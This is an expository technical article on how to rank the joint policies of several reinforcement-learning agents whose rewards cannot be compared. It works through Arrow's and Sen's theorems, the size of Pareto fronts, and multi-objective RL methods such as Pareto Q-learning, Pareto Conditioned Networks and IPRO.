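# Comparison-free criteria for collective agent behavior when rewards are incommensurable

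## Why rewards in different units cannot simply be added

Many engineered systems contain several agents with their own goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions and does better or worse as a result, such as a delivery robot, a trading program or a household with solar panels. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the goal is expressed as a reward, a number the agent receives after each action. An agent's return is the total reward it expects from a given way of behaving. A joint policy is a rule that determines how all the agents behave together. Each joint policy yields a return vector, which lists every agent's return. Choosing a joint policy therefore requires deciding what makes one return vector better than another.

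Adding up each list and choosing the one with the largest sum treats a unit of reward for one agent as worth a unit for any other, and often nothing supports that assumption. Rewards are incommensurable when no rate of exchange between the agents is meaningful, or when nobody knows the rate. Economists were the first to face this problem, with people's well-being in place of rewards. They use "interpersonal comparison" for any claim that one party's gain or level is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Most theory about choosing without such comparisons comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision.

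### Six joint policies and three sums

Suppose two robots, agents A and B, share a building. Agent A's return is the number of parcels it delivers, agent B's is the number of rooms it cleans, and six joint policies are available.

| Joint policy | A (parcels) | B (rooms) | A + B | A + 2B | A + 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P2 | 9 | 4 | **13** | 17 | 49 |
| P3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 66 |
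| P4 | 3 | 9 | 12 | **21** | 93 |
| P5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | **100** |
| P6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 55 |

The plain sum is largest at P2. If the engineer who programmed B awards two points per room instead of one, B still ranks the six policies from P5 down to P1, and A's ranking is also unchanged, but the largest sum moves to P4. At ten points per room it moves to P5, under which A delivers nothing. With *w* points per room, the sum is largest at P1 when *w* is below 0.25, at P2 between 0.25 and 1.2, at P4 between 1.2 and 3, and at P5 above 3. An average has the same problem because it is the sum divided by two.

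In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to summing the rewards of several people whose values one AI system has to respect. Doubling one person's reward function can change which policy is best for the sum without changing which policy is best for that person.

A hand-written reward has no correct scale, since the programmer chooses the number of points per room. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a standard graduate textbook of game theory starts from each player's preferences and uses payoff numbers only to represent them. Writing down a payoff function means choosing one of many ways to represent the same preferences.

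Rewards that a program infers from an agent's behavior (inverse reinforcement learning) also have no fixed scale or zero point. If *d(s,a)* is the share of time that a policy spends in situation *s* taking action *a*, and R is the reward, the policy's average return is J = Σ *d(s,a)* · R(*s,a*). A positive affine transformation replaces R with αR + β, where α is positive and β is a constant. Because the shares add up to 1, the new return is αJ + β. This holds for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the agent's best policy is still its best. An observer who watches the agent forever sees the same behavior under either reward. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the observer recovers the reward without error, but even then its scale is undetermined.

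### No exchange rate, or an unknown one

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that some authors use it where one can say which of two things is better but not by how much. The entry itself reserves the word for pairs in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good. When two agents' rewards are incommensurable, there is no exchange rate between them, and this can happen for quite different reasons.

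There may be no rate for converting one reward into the other. Kenneth Arrow took this view of utility, economists' measure of how well off a person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes him as writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Or a rate may exist that nobody at hand knows. If one company owns both robots and bills its customers for parcels and for rooms, its price list contains a rate, even if the programmer has not seen it.

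This problem arises in electricity grids. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) studies how a grid operator should cut back rooftop solar panels when the local network cannot carry all their power. Wholesale markets treat a unit of energy as comparable across traders because it has a price. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani find this comparison hard to justify for households without detailed work on what energy brings each customer, so they leave each household's benefit on its own scale. Their reasoning seems to imply that the exchange rate between households' benefits is unknown rather than nonexistent, though the mathematics they use is the same in both cases.

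Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from those that are meaningful but unavailable, and describes two responses to the second kind. A conservative designer ranks two outcomes only if the available information makes clear which has the larger sum. A more radical designer estimates the missing information, for instance by giving each agent's worst outcome 0 points, the next worst 1, and so on, and then adding the points. If no exchange rate between the agents' rewards exists, this estimate cannot be right or wrong. The conservative response works whether or not a rate exists, so it suits a designer who is unsure.

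### How much information the numbers carry

Several levels of information lie between a bare ranking and a full exchange rate. The economist Amartya Sen found an exact way to state them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes. The method is to decide which sets of numbers contain the same information, then require the same group ranking from all of them. The table lists the usual cases, each with a claim about the robots that it would make meaningful. The claims in the last three rows hold only for someone who accepts that a parcel and a room count equally.

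| Information | Permitted changes to the returns | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Any increasing function, a separate one for each agent | A prefers P2 to P3 |
| Cardinal, no comparison | A positive affine transformation, a separate one for each agent | A loses three times as much from P2 to P3 as from P1 to P2 |
| Level comparison | Any increasing function, the same one for all agents | Under P2, B is worse off than A |
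| Unit comparison | Affine, with the same multiplier for all agents but separate constants | From P2 to P3, A loses more than B gains |
| Full comparison | One positive affine transformation for all agents | Both of the two claims above |

Inferred rewards belong in the second row, since behavior leaves each agent's multiplier and constant free.

*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) points out that level comparison and unit comparison are independent. They therefore do not fit into a single sequence from weaker to stronger, though people often describe them that way. In the robot example, the maximin rule, which prefers the outcome where the worst-off agent has most, selects P3, where the lower return is 6. Adding 100 to all of B's numbers preserves unit comparisons, and the sum stays largest at P2, but maximin now selects P1 because A has become the worse-off agent everywhere.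 Squaring both agents' original numbers preserves level comparisons, and maximin stays at P3, but the largest sum moves from P2 to a tie between P1 and P5. So a designer who wants to protect the worst-off agent needs to know who that is, and a designer who wants the largest total needs to know how one agent's gains trade off against the other's.

### Pareto dominance

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. Rescaling an agent's rewards doesn't affect this criterion, because the criterion never compares one agent's rewards with another's.

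The only dominance relation among the six policies is between P3 and P6, with P3 scoring six parcels and six rooms against P6's five of each. P2 beats P6 by four parcels but does not dominate it, because it falls one room short. The criterion therefore removes only P6. The five remaining return vectors form the Pareto front, the set that no available return vector dominates.

Pareto dominance does not rank P2 against P3, but this does not mean they are equally good. Suppose A delivers one more parcel under P2, so that the policy now returns (10,4). The new version dominates the old one. If the old version were exactly as good as P3, the new one would have to be better than P3, yet Pareto dominance does not rank those two either. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. Joseph Raz applied it to the choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where making the legal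 career slightly better does not settle the choice.

### The theorems of Arrow and Sen

Five survivors out of six is a thin result, and a designer might hope for a rule that ranks everything and still compares nobody. In 1951 Arrow proved that no such rule meets five modest-looking conditions. In terms of agents and outcomes they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the agents turn out to have.
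- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties and never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers one outcome to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how each agent ranks those two.

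With three or more outcomes, no rule satisfies all five.

Majority voting is a sensible method, but it can break one of these conditions. Suppose three agents rank three outcomes as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle and no outcome is best.

Independence is the hardest condition to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by position, here four for first place down to one for last. If three voters rank four candidates ABCD, BACD and BACD, B leads A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, making the ballot ACDB, B drops to 9 points and A wins, though no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B. If C and D are then removed from these new ballots, with two points for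 first place and one for second, B leads again by 5 points to 4. Under a rule of this kind, how two outcomes rank against each other can depend on which other outcomes are available.

Arrow's rule receives only rankings, but reward functions also show how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. For example, A loses one parcel in going from P1 to P2 and three in going from P2 to P3. Sen therefore let the rule receive the numbers, under the information in the second row of the table, and kept the other conditions. Independence now requires that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on the agents' returns from those two. In 1970 Sen proved that the impossibility remains.

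The reason is that two points determine a line. A's rewards for P2 and P3 are 9 and 6 parcels. Squaring turns these numbers into 81 and 36, and so does the affine transformation 15*x* − 54. If a rule uses only two outcomes at a time and must give the same verdict after any affine change, it must therefore also give the same verdict after squaring. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, prove that this works for every increasing function and every agent, so the verdict can depend only on the agents' rankings and not on their strengths of preference. Roberts explains that, without comparison between agents, a strength is a ratio between two of an agent's own gains, and stating one takes at least three outcomes. Under independence, the rule cannot use the third. For learned rewards this is the more damaging of the two theorems, because it shows that even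 knowing everything behavior can reveal about an agent's reward does not help.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for all possible rankings, so it doesn't stop an engineer with two robots and six known policies from ordering those policies by hand. The economist Paul Samuelson defended welfare economics along these lines. Later theorems do cover single cases, but they need the stronger premise that whenever two pairs of outcomes show the same pattern of preferences, the group must rank both pairs the same way. Robot A prefers P1 to P2 and P4 to P5, and robot B disagrees both times, so under this premise the group must treat giving up one parcel for four rooms exactly like giving up three parcels for one room. Samuelson ridiculed the premise, with some justification. However, Arrow's original theorem does apply when someone must fix the rule before learning the rewards, as most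 designers of learning systems must.

### What the theorems leave open

Each condition marks a possible exit, and practical criteria differ mainly in which one they take.

A designer can give up the complete ranking. A Pareto front is explicitly incomplete, and someone else has to make the final choice. Treating the unranked pairs as ties does not produce a consistent ranking, because P6 would then tie with P2, and P2 with P3, while P3 beats P6. Allan Gibbard showed that if a group tolerates such ties and keeps Arrow's other conditions, the only possible rules are oligarchies, in which some set of agents decides whenever its members all agree and each member can veto any strict preference that goes against their own. Pareto dominance is the oligarchy that includes every agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this an unpromising escape for a society, but giving each agent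 a veto is more acceptable when the agents are two robots.

Giving up independence makes a complete ranking possible, but the ranking then depends on which policies are available. The Borda count and relative utilitarianism both work this way. Relative utilitarianism rescales each agent's returns to run from 0 at its worst available outcome to 1 at its best, then adds them. With the six policies, both robots' returns range from 0 to 10, so a parcel counts as much as a room and P2 comes first. Adding a seventh policy with returns (20,0) doubles A's range, so each parcel counts half as much as before and P4 comes first, even though the new policy is not itself chosen. Matt and colleagues accept a controlled version of this dependence. For each household, they fix a fallback and the best outcome it could hope for, then maximize the smallest share of the distance between the two that any household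 covers.

Most social choice theorists count such rules as proof that a group can do without interpersonal comparisons of welfare. Baccelli agrees that the rules don't compare welfare, but argues that they still compare agents by rank or by share of range. For a designer, Baccelli's reading is more useful because relative utilitarianism does contain an exchange rate between parcels and rooms, which depends on the menu of options.

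Dictatorship, which ranks outcomes by one agent's return and ignores the rest, also remains available. Blackorby and Bossert report that a rule must be dictatorial if it satisfies weak Pareto, makes no comparisons between agents, and never reverses a strict ranking because of a tiny change in returns. Dictatorship selects P1 if the chosen agent is A and P5 if it is B. Lexicographic rules are a milder version that use the second agent's return wherever the first agent is indifferent.

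There is a less familiar way out when each agent's returns have a meaningful zero, so that only the multiplier is free. Baccelli points to a theorem for this case: if all returns are positive, a rule can rank outcomes by the product of the agents' returns, each raised to some positive power, and still satisfy independence and the other conditions. Zero parcels and zero rooms are natural zeros. The theorem does not cover P1 and P5, because one agent gets nothing in each. With equal powers, P2 and P3 tie for first at 36, and they still tie, at 360, when B's numbers are multiplied by ten. Inferred rewards have no natural zero, but one can be set at the default outcome, which follows if the agents reach no agreement.

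The last option is to allow some comparison between agents' rewards. According to Roberts, if only levels can be compared, the group can only follow one agent's level in each outcome. If agents' identities must not matter and the worse-off must count for at least as much as the better-off, that agent is the worst-off one, which gives P3. If only units can be compared, the result is a weighted sum, or a plain sum if identities must not matter. Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns choice under risk, also gives a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. Lorenz dominance, which compares running totals from the worst-off agent upward, requires comparing both levels and units. Sen's partial comparability requires less than full unit comparison, since it bounds the exchange rate between units without fixing it.

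## How many outcomes survive Pareto dominance

Pareto dominance removed only one of the robots' six joint policies. In other cases it removes almost every outcome, or none. The result depends on how much the agents' interests conflict, how many agents there are, and how many outcomes they can choose from.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

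Mutual cooperation (3,3) dominates mutual defection (1,1), and there is no other dominance relation. Three of the four outcomes are therefore Pareto optimal (on the Pareto front). In two of these three, one player exploits the other. The outcome (5,0) survives because every other outcome gives the first player less than 5. In general, an outcome that one agent strictly prefers to all others is Pareto optimal, however bad it is for everyone else. P1 and P5 survive in the robot example for this reason.

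Pareto dominance rules out mutual defection, the outcome that self-interest leads to. Defecting yields a reward of 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. A designer who applies the criterion will reject this equilibrium but still has to choose among mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

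### A front that doubles with every decision

Where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, no outcome dominates another and the front contains every outcome. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) shows how large such a front can become. In its example, a planner chooses at each step which of two agents receives a reward, and step *k*, counting from 0, is worth 2ᵏ. Three steps give eight return vectors.

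| Who gets 1 | Who gets 2 | Who gets 4 | Return vector (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | (0,7) |
| A | B | B | (1,6) |
| B | A | B | (2,5) |
| A | A | B | (3,4) |
| B | B | A | (4,3) |
| A | B | A | (5,2) |
| B | A | A | (6,1) |
| A | A | A | (7,0) |

No two vectors are the same, because the three decisions act as the binary digits of A's return. The two returns always add up to 7, so raising one lowers the other, and all eight vectors are Pareto optimal.

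With *N* steps there are 2ᴺ return vectors, and all of them are on the front. Twenty steps give 1,048,576. If the planner may also randomize, the expected returns can fall anywhere on the line between the two extremes, so the front is infinite. Perny and colleagues note that even deciding whether any policy without randomization dominates a single given return vector is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every large case.

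The chain is a worst case because pure conflict keeps every return vector on the Pareto front and the doubling rewards give each policy a different one. If every step were worth 1, twenty steps would still allow over a million policies, but they would produce only 21 different return vectors.

A designer also rarely needs the whole front, and algorithms that learn one usually approximate it. Perny and colleagues calculate that 146 vectors are enough to represent the million at a tolerance of 10%. This means that for every vector on the front, at least one of the 146 would match or beat it for both agents if its own returns were 10% higher. The tolerance is a percentage of each agent's own return, so it requires a meaningful zero for each agent but no exchange rate between them. Approximation helps much less when there are many agents, because the upper bound on the number of vectors needed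 is 146 raised to one less than the number of agents. With the same range of returns, that is 21,316 for three agents and about 3.1 million for four. Lorenz dominance would reduce the eight vectors to the two most equal, (3,4) and (4,3), but it requires comparing the agents.

### Adding agents

Every agent can block a dominance relation, so a larger group makes dominance rarer. *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) proves that new members never remove an outcome from the front if no agent is indifferent between two outcomes. Anything that dominated the outcome in the larger group would be better for every original member, so it would already have dominated the outcome in the original group. New members can also add outcomes to the front. If a third robot joined the first two and preferred P6 to P3, nothing would dominate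 P6 and all six policies would survive.

Suppose that *d* agents rank the outcomes at random, independently and without ties. The first of two outcomes dominates the second only if all *d* agents prefer it, which has probability 2⁻ᵈ. The second is equally likely to dominate the first, so the chance that either dominates the other is 2¹⁻ᵈ, and each additional agent halves it.

The expected size of the front among *n* such outcomes follows from a recursion. Database researchers use it to predict how many records will survive a search by several criteria, and they call the surviving records a skyline. Canali (2022), in *A survey on flexible/restricted skyline and their applicability*, gives it as

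*l*(*d*, *n*) = *l*(*d*, *n* − 1) + *l*(*d* − 1, *n*) / *n*

where *l* is the expected number of undominated outcomes. It starts from *l*(1, *n*) = 1, since a single agent has one favorite, and *l*(*d*, 1) = 1.

The recursion comes from setting aside the outcome that the last agent likes least. This outcome cannot dominate any other, so removing it does not affect which of the other *n* − 1 survive. Their expected number, *l*(*d*, *n* − 1), is the first term. Because the last agent prefers every other outcome, the outcome set aside survives only if none of them dominates it for the remaining *d* − 1 agents. On average, *l*(*d* − 1, *n*) outcomes are undominated for those agents, and each of the *n* outcomes is equally likely to be among them. The outcome set aside therefore survives with probability *l*(*d* − 1, *n*)/*n*, which is the second term.

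| Agents | Chance that one of two outcomes dominates the other | Expected survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 14.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27.9 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 93.8 |

With two or three agents, Pareto dominance can eliminate most outcomes, and the share it eliminates grows with the number of outcomes. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, report that for a fixed number of agents *d*, the expected number of undominated outcomes grows in proportion to (ln *n*)ᵈ⁻¹, far slower than the total number of outcomes *n*. If three agents rank a million random outcomes, only about 104 are expected to remain.

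Adding agents reverses this. Ilienko and Jin prove that beyond a threshold of about 2 log₂ *n* agents, a random set of *n* outcomes probably contains no dominated outcome. Roughly, there are *n*² ways to pick one outcome and another that might dominate it, and with *d* agents each pick has a 2⁻ᵈ chance of being a dominance relation, so the expected number of such relations falls to one when 2ᵈ equals *n*². The threshold grows slowly with the number of outcomes, from about 13 agents for a hundred outcomes to about 40 for a million. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, identify the growth in undominated outcomes as an obstacle to learning with many objectives.

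### When agents want similar things

Real agents' rankings of outcomes are seldom independent of one another. *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries* (2012) notes that, among database records, one record dominates all the rest if the criteria agree perfectly, while every record survives if two criteria are exactly opposed. With independent criteria, the number of survivors falls between these extremes.

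The small examples so far are closer to the second extreme. If two rankings of six outcomes are independent, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6, or about 2.5, outcomes survive on average, but five survive in the robot example. The average for four outcomes is about 2.1, but three survive in the prisoner's dilemma. Both examples consist mostly of trade-offs, so they understate how many outcomes Pareto dominance can remove. A realistic set of joint policies would include many that are bad for both robots, such as those in which they block each other in a corridor or let their batteries run flat, and Pareto dominance would remove these.

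If two agents rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order, every outcome is on the Pareto front, however well the rest of the group agrees. This is because adding agents never removes an outcome from the front. Shared interests shrink the front only if they extend across the whole group.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues tested how far human preferences depart from independence in seven sets of preferences, including 5,000 people's preferences over ten kinds of sushi and ten people's ratings of the same 298 films. For groups of different sizes, they compared the share of Pareto-optimal options with a formula that Barry O'Neill published in 1981, which gives the same values as the recursion. In six of the seven sets, the share grew more slowly with group size than the formula predicts. They attribute this to shared tastes. For example, most people like fatty tuna and few like cucumber rolls.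 The exception was a set of preferences about organizing an academic conference, where the participants had no particular event in mind and the speakers were fictional.

The Pareto front's share of the options still grew with group size when members had shared tastes, but more slowly. In groups of nine choosing from a short list, the options that were Pareto optimal for five of the members made up 76% of the whole group's front on average. With hundreds or thousands of options, they made up 30%, so most of the front came from adding the other four members.

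Ties can also shrink a front, since an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes cannot stop one from dominating the other. Canali notes that treating similar values as equal creates some dominance relations and destroys others, but with many criteria it creates more than it destroys. Suppose that neither robot cares about the difference between 9 and 10 units of its own work. P2 then dominates P1, because A is indifferent and B cleans four rooms instead of none. P4 dominates P5 in the same way. This removes the two policies in which one robot achieves nothing and leaves P2, P3 and P4. It requires a judgment about which differences matter to each agent, but no comparison between agents.

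### A setting in which every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that Pareto dominance rules out no policies in one setting, where a single agent does not know which environment it is in. An environment is a rule that determines what the agent observes, and how much reward it receives, after each action. Each policy has one expected return for each possible environment, and dominance compares policies on these returns instead of on the returns of different agents.

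The theorem concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives a weight to every computable environment (roughly, every one that a program can simulate) and maximizes its weighted average return. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that such an agent is Pareto optimal and called this a necessary condition for optimal behavior. The later theorem shows that every policy is Pareto optimal if the set of environments includes all the computable ones.

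The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that policy Y dominates policy X. The two must differ somewhere, so take the first history of actions and observations after which they act differently. Now construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes X's next action and 0 forever if it takes any other. X does better than Y in this environment, so Y does not dominate X. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each one favors one policy over another. A buddy environment depends only on a finite history and one action, so a program can simulate it even if no program can compute policy X. It also needs only finitely many states, so the theorem holds for much smaller sets of environments too.

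The entries in these return vectors correspond to environments, not agents, so the theorem does not apply directly to two robots with known rewards. The argument carries over to a group if, for any two outcomes, at least one agent strictly prefers the first and at least one strictly prefers the second, because no outcome can then dominate another. Two agents with opposite rankings meet this condition, as in the chain of decisions. Without such a pair, the group's rewards must be varied enough to meet it.

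Uncertainty about rewards can have the same effect as a large group. Suppose a designer does not know B's reward and accepts only changes that are improvements under every reward B might have. Each candidate reward then blocks changes just as an additional agent would. If the candidates are varied enough to include a buddy for every policy, the designer can never justify a change. Pareto dominance therefore helps only a designer who can exclude most conceivable rewards in advance.

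One way to rank policies despite the theorem is to give each environment a weight and maximize the weighted sum, as AIXI does. The result then depends heavily on the weights, as it did on the exchange rate in the robot example. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some admissible choice of weights brings its score as close to the maximum as desired.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a different standard, asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's expected return to approach that of the best policy for its actual environment as the agent learns. Some agents meet this standard because they can learn which environment they are in. A group of agents with conflicting rewards has no equivalent solution, because all the rewards are real at the same time and more learning does not reduce them to one.

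## Learning the whole Pareto front with reinforcement learning

The robot example lists every return vector, but a real designer has two robots and a building, or a simulation of one, and must find out by trial and error which returns are possible. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) addresses this problem. The reward after each action is a vector instead of a single number, and training usually produces a set of policies, from which a person or another program picks one.

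Most MORL research concerns a single decision-maker with several aims, such as a power company that wants electricity from a dam without flooding the towns below. The algorithms also work for several agents if one controller directs them all and each agent's reward is one entry in the reward vector. The algorithms then learn a set of joint policies.

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe two situations in which it makes sense to learn a set of policies. The right weights may become known only after training, for instance because they depend on market prices, or nobody may be able to write them down at all. In the second situation, a patient may be unable to state a formula for trading side effects against the chance of a cure, but can still choose from a list of treatments. A utility function turns a return vector into a single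 score, and a coverage set contains at least one best policy for every utility function the user might have. If the designer knows only that more is better for each agent, the Pareto front is a coverage set. If the utility function must be a weighted sum, a smaller set called the convex coverage set is enough.

### What weighted sums miss

In the robot example, the convex coverage set is P1, P2, P4 and P5. Each of these has the largest weighted sum for some number of points per room. No single policy dominates P3, but it never has the largest weighted sum.

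The reason is that P2 and P4 can be mixed. If the controller tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between them, the expected returns are (6, 6.5), which dominate P3's (6, 6). The mix's weighted sum is the average of the sums for P2 and P4, so at least one of those two scores as high as the mix. P3 scores lower than the mix whenever rooms have positive weight, so it always scores lower than at least one of P2 and P4.

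This counts against P3 only if the controller may randomize. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that, in problems with finitely many situations and actions, the returns of all policies, including randomized ones, form a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are the returns of deterministic policies. With two objectives, the front consists of straight lines between neighboring corners. For the robots, these lines run from P1 to P2 to P4 to P5, and P3 lies inside the shape. Randomization therefore removes P3 from the front but adds infinitely many mixes.

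A good reason to avoid randomizing is that 6.5 rooms is an average of days with four rooms and days with nine. If the people B serves need at least five clean rooms every day, randomizing leaves them with too few on half the days, while P3 always provides enough. MORL researchers distinguish between applying the utility function to average returns and applying it to each run before averaging. Only the first guarantees that the mix is better than P3.

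Agents can sometimes use memory instead of a coin flip. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that can either collect a package, for a reward of (3,0), or deliver one, for (0,3). A deterministic robot without memory must do the same thing forever, but one that remembers its last action can alternate. The two cleaning and delivery robots could also alternate between P2 and P4 on successive days. Whether P3 belongs on the front therefore depends on which policies the designer allows, even though the rewards stay the same.

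### Pareto Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(*s,a*), for each situation *s* and action *a*. The number estimates the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After each step the program makes the update

Q(*s,a*) ← Q(*s,a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′,a′*) − Q(*s,a*)]

where *r* is the reward, *s′* the next situation, α the size of the correction and γ a discount on later rewards. The maximum runs over the next actions *a′*. With vector rewards there may be no maximum, since neither of two vectors need dominate the other.

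*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of vectors in each table entry instead of a number and removes dominated vectors instead of taking a maximum. It was the first algorithm of its type that did not rely on weighted sums. Perny and colleagues' chain of three decisions, worth 1, 2 and 4, shows how the sets grow. At the last decision, the possible returns are (4,0) and (0,4). One decision earlier, giving A the reward of 2 leads to (6,0) or (2,4), and giving it to B leads to (4,2) or (0,6). None of these dominates another, so all four pass back to the first decision, where giving the reward of 1 to either A or B produces eight vectors.

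Updating a set of vectors is harder than updating a number, because the program would need to match each old vector to a new one. Pareto Q-learning avoids this matching by storing the average immediate reward separately from the set of future returns. The average is a single vector, so the program can update it in the usual way and add it to each future return when needed.

The program also must decide which actions to explore, so it needs to rank sets of vectors. One of the three methods that Van Moffaert and Nowé propose uses hypervolume, which has since become the standard measure of a learned front. Hypervolume is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the vectors in the set. With a reference point of (0,0), the full front of the robot example has a hypervolume of 57, and the convex coverage set has 51. The difference of 6 is the area that only P3 covers.

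Pareto Q-learning finds the entire front of deterministic policies, including those like P3, if the program tries every action in every situation often enough. But its tables suit only small problems, because the sets grow with the front.

### Pareto Conditioned Networks

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, replaced the table with one neural network that receives the desired returns as an input. Training works as follows:

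1. The robots act at random for a few episodes. Suppose that one episode ends with six parcels and six rooms. Each step becomes a training example that pairs the situation, the time left and the returns still to come with the action the robots took.
2. The network learns to predict the action from the other three items. This is ordinary classification, like learning to label photographs.
3. The program picks an undominated episode and raises the target for one agent, for example from (6,6) to (6,7). The increase is random, up to one standard deviation of that agent's returns among the undominated episodes. The robots then act on the network's predictions, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.
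4. The new episode joins the training data under the returns it actually achieved. An attempt at (6,7) that ends at (5,7) is therefore still a correct example of how to reach (5,7).

Once the network is trained, a user enters a target return vector and the network outputs actions meant to achieve it. Michailidis and colleagues later built Lorenz Conditioned Networks on this design.

Reymond and colleagues tested the method on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades fuel for treasure. Its front has ten vectors, and weighted sums miss the eight between the two ends, as they miss P3. Only Pareto Conditioned Networks found all ten. A competing method that trains a separate policy for each set of weights found only the two ends, yet its average hypervolume was 22,437, less than 2% below the 22,845 for Pareto Conditioned Networks. A method can therefore have a high hypervolume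 while missing most of the front.

The method also worked with up to nine objectives in an artificial grid world, where the competing method with separate policies required too much computation beyond five. But it isn't guaranteed to find the front, and Reymond and colleagues' design suits environments without chance events, because a lucky episode can teach the network that a poor action leads to high returns.

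### IPRO and its guarantee

Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), does provide a guarantee. It repeatedly checks whether some policy gives every agent more than a stated minimum. Each check is a constrained problem with a single objective, for which many methods already exist.

IPRO first maximizes each agent's return separately, which finds P1 and P5 and shows that neither agent's return can exceed 10. It then searches from the lowest possible returns, (0,0). Suppose it searches only deterministic policies, measures each agent's gain over the minimum as a share of that agent's range, and selects the policy for which the smaller of the two gains is largest.

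| Minimum for A and B | Policy found |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | P3, with returns (6,6) |
| (6,0) | P2, with returns (9,4) |
| (0,6) | P4, with returns (3,9) |
| (9,0) | None |
| (6,4) | None |
| (3,6) | None |
| (0,9) | None |

Every search rules out part of the search space. After finding P3, IPRO can discard everything P3 dominates. It can also rule out any policy that gives both agents more than 6, because P3 would not be optimal if such a policy existed. If a search fails, no policy beats that search's minimum for both agents. Seven searches are enough to show that the five known policies are the entire front.

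A designer can also stop early. After the first three searches, the corners of the remaining space show that any undiscovered vector on the front is within 3 units of a known one for each agent. Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO can always calculate such a bound and that the bound never grows. For any positive tolerance τ, the algorithm reaches it in a finite number of searches. If *kⱼ* is the range of agent *j*'s returns divided by τ and rounded up, the number of searches is at most

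∏ *kⱼ* − ∏ (*kⱼ* − 1)

With ranges of 10 and a tolerance of 1, this is 19 searches for two agents, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. The guarantee therefore requires a lot of computation for large groups, whose fronts also tend to be larger.

The proof assumes that each search gives a correct answer. For deterministic policies with memory, even one search is NP-hard, so in the experiments IPRO used standard deep reinforcement learning methods that can miss a solution. IPRO can detect and revise an earlier error only when a later result contradicts it.

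Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with Pareto Conditioned Networks and two algorithms that learn convex coverage sets, GPI-LS and Envelope. For each vector on the best known front, they measured the distance to the nearest vector an algorithm found. The table gives the largest of these distances, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. For IPRO, it shows the best and worst of three versions that use different learning methods.

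| Problem | IPRO | Pareto Conditioned Networks | GPI-LS | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 28.6 |
| Minecart (3 objectives) | 0.54 to 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MO-Reacher (4 objectives) | 2.84 to 15.02 | 18.95 | 8.5 | 11.41 |

The convex methods do best on Minecart, whose front is convex by design, and worst on Deep Sea Treasure. IPRO is competitive on all three environments, but its results on MO-Reacher depend heavily on the choice of learning method. IPRO also needs more experience than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time.

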